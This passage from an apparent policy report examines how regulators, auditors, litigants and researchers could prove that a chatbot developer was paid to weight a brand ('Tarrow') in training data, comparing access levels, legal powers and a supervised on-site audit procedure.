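State legislatures have concentrated on problems other than paid influence in chatbots' answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) lists the main privacy, AI and advertising bills that reached California's governor that year, and none covers it. One limits targeted advertising to children by companion chatbots. A New Jersey bill would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising and make developers liable for injuries their chatbots cause (Giella, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in November.

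### Matching the evidence to the access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access includes the weights and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

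The four parts of an accusation against Tarrow's partner need different levels:

| What the investigator has to show | Best evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers Tarrow | Many sampled answers or token probabilities, compared with other models | Black-box or grey-box |
| Particular data caused the preference | Retraining with that data at its ordinary weight | White-box, plus the training data and code |
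| The data had unusual weight | Sampling settings, training code, and counts by brand and source | Outside-the-box |
| Someone paid for the weight | Contracts, invoices, messages and testimony | Business records of either company |

More access to the model does not help with the last row, and the contract may not mention training. It could describe a content licence, a research partnership or a discount on cloud computing, while the parties discuss "visibility" only by email. Dates can help connect the contract to the training. If the "consumer guides" source entered the data mix a week after Tarrow's first payment, and no engineer had asked for it or tested it, the innocent explanations become much less likely.

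Investigators should also look for reports on results. Tarrow cannot see its multiplier, so it would want proof that it got what it paid for. The developer might have measured the recommendation rate before and after training and sent Tarrow the figures. Such a report would be evidence of both the preference and the payment, and might include the comparison model, which would be expensive for an outsider to train.

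### Who can get what

The next table compares four kinds of investigator. "Training record" includes the sampling weights and the code.

| Investigator | Model's answers | Weights | Training record | Payment records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes | Yes in the EU, less certain in the US | Yes, if relevant to its legal powers | Yes, for consumer regulators |
| Auditor whom a regulator appoints | Yes | If the regulator can get them | If the regulator can get it | Only if the appointment covers them |
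| Litigant | Yes | By court order | By court order | By court order |
| Independent researcher | Yes | Only if published | Only if published | No |

An auditor appointed by a regulator can use the regulator's powers but must meet the regulator's conditions. Under the July regulation, the European Commission considers an expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months and checks the expert's security arrangements. The developer can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or skills. These conditions could leave few candidates, because the field is small and many specialists have worked for the leading laboratories. In the United States, FTC privacy settlements have often required a company to hire an independent assessor, and a settlement over paid recommendations could do the same.

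A rival such as Pellan could sue Tarrow's partner for false advertising. American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, including electronic data, but a complaint must first contain enough facts to make the accusation plausible. Pellan would have to gather those facts from outside. It might be enough to show that a preference for Tarrow appeared in one developer's models after one update, and that the models had memorized Tarrow reviews but no Pellan reviews from the same website. Pellan could therefore get access to the training record with evidence too weak to win the case.

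European courts generally order less disclosure. But when a consumer group brings a collective action, Article 18 of the Representative Actions Directive allows a court to order a company to produce evidence once the group has supplied the evidence it could reasonably obtain.

Independent researchers are in the weakest position. The AI Act gives them no right to inspect a model, so for a closed chatbot they depend on the API, the public summaries and whatever the developer volunteers. They may still be the first to notice a preference, and they can report it to someone with more power.

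### Developers' objections and supervised access

Developers have real reasons to refuse. A competitor could copy their data mixtures, which took expensive experiments to develop. In its suit against California, xAI argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Training data can also contain personal information and users' conversations. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Audits also take engineers' time and, if they involve retraining, chips.

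All four objections are strong against publishing the record or sending it to an auditor's office, but much weaker against letting a few people examine it under supervision at the developer's site. An audit of Tarrow needs counts of shoe reviews and the rules that set their weight, not anyone's private conversations. The weights and data can stay on site, and counting costs very little compared with training.

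Courts and regulators already use similar arrangements. In 2024, OpenAI agreed in a copyright case to let authors' representatives inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. The July regulation lets an accused developer's outside lawyers and technical experts read unredacted documents under confidentiality terms, if necessary at the European Commission's premises. That rule protects the defence, but it shows that regulators can share secrets with named people without publishing them.

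For a brand audit, supervised access could work like this:

1. Before it knows which brand is under suspicion, the developer gives the regulator hashes of its data files, sampling settings, code and checkpoints, so that later changes would show.
2. The auditor brings a list of several hundred brands from many product categories, with Tarrow among them.
3. On an isolated machine at the developer's site, the auditor counts how often training used favourable and unfavourable text about each brand, and which sources the text came from.
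4. The developer checks the results for personal data and trade secrets before they leave the site. The regulator settles any dispute about what to remove.
5. If Tarrow stands out, the auditor reads the relevant code and files and asks for retraining on the developer's chips. The regulator separately demands the payment records from both companies.

The long list of brands protects the investigation because the developer cannot prepare an explanation for Tarrow alone. It also protects the developer from an auditor who looks only for incriminating evidence.

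If the accused company supervises the audit, it can erase the auditor's work, even by accident. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times told a court that OpenAI engineers had erased search data from a virtual machine on which the newspaper's team was examining training data. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional, but the team had to redo a good deal of work. Keeping the auditor's working files on storage that the regulator controls would avoid such losses, and the developer could still prevent anyone from taking its data away.

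An audit also depends on the developer having kept the records. American companies must preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but until then they can often delete old checkpoints routinely. The EU's July regulation gives the European Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from when the conduct ends if it is ongoing, but does not require developers to save checkpoints for that long. Requiring them to keep sampling settings, data hashes and training code for five years would cost little, because these files are tiny next to the data. Checkpoints take far more storage, so a rule might require only a few from each stage of training.
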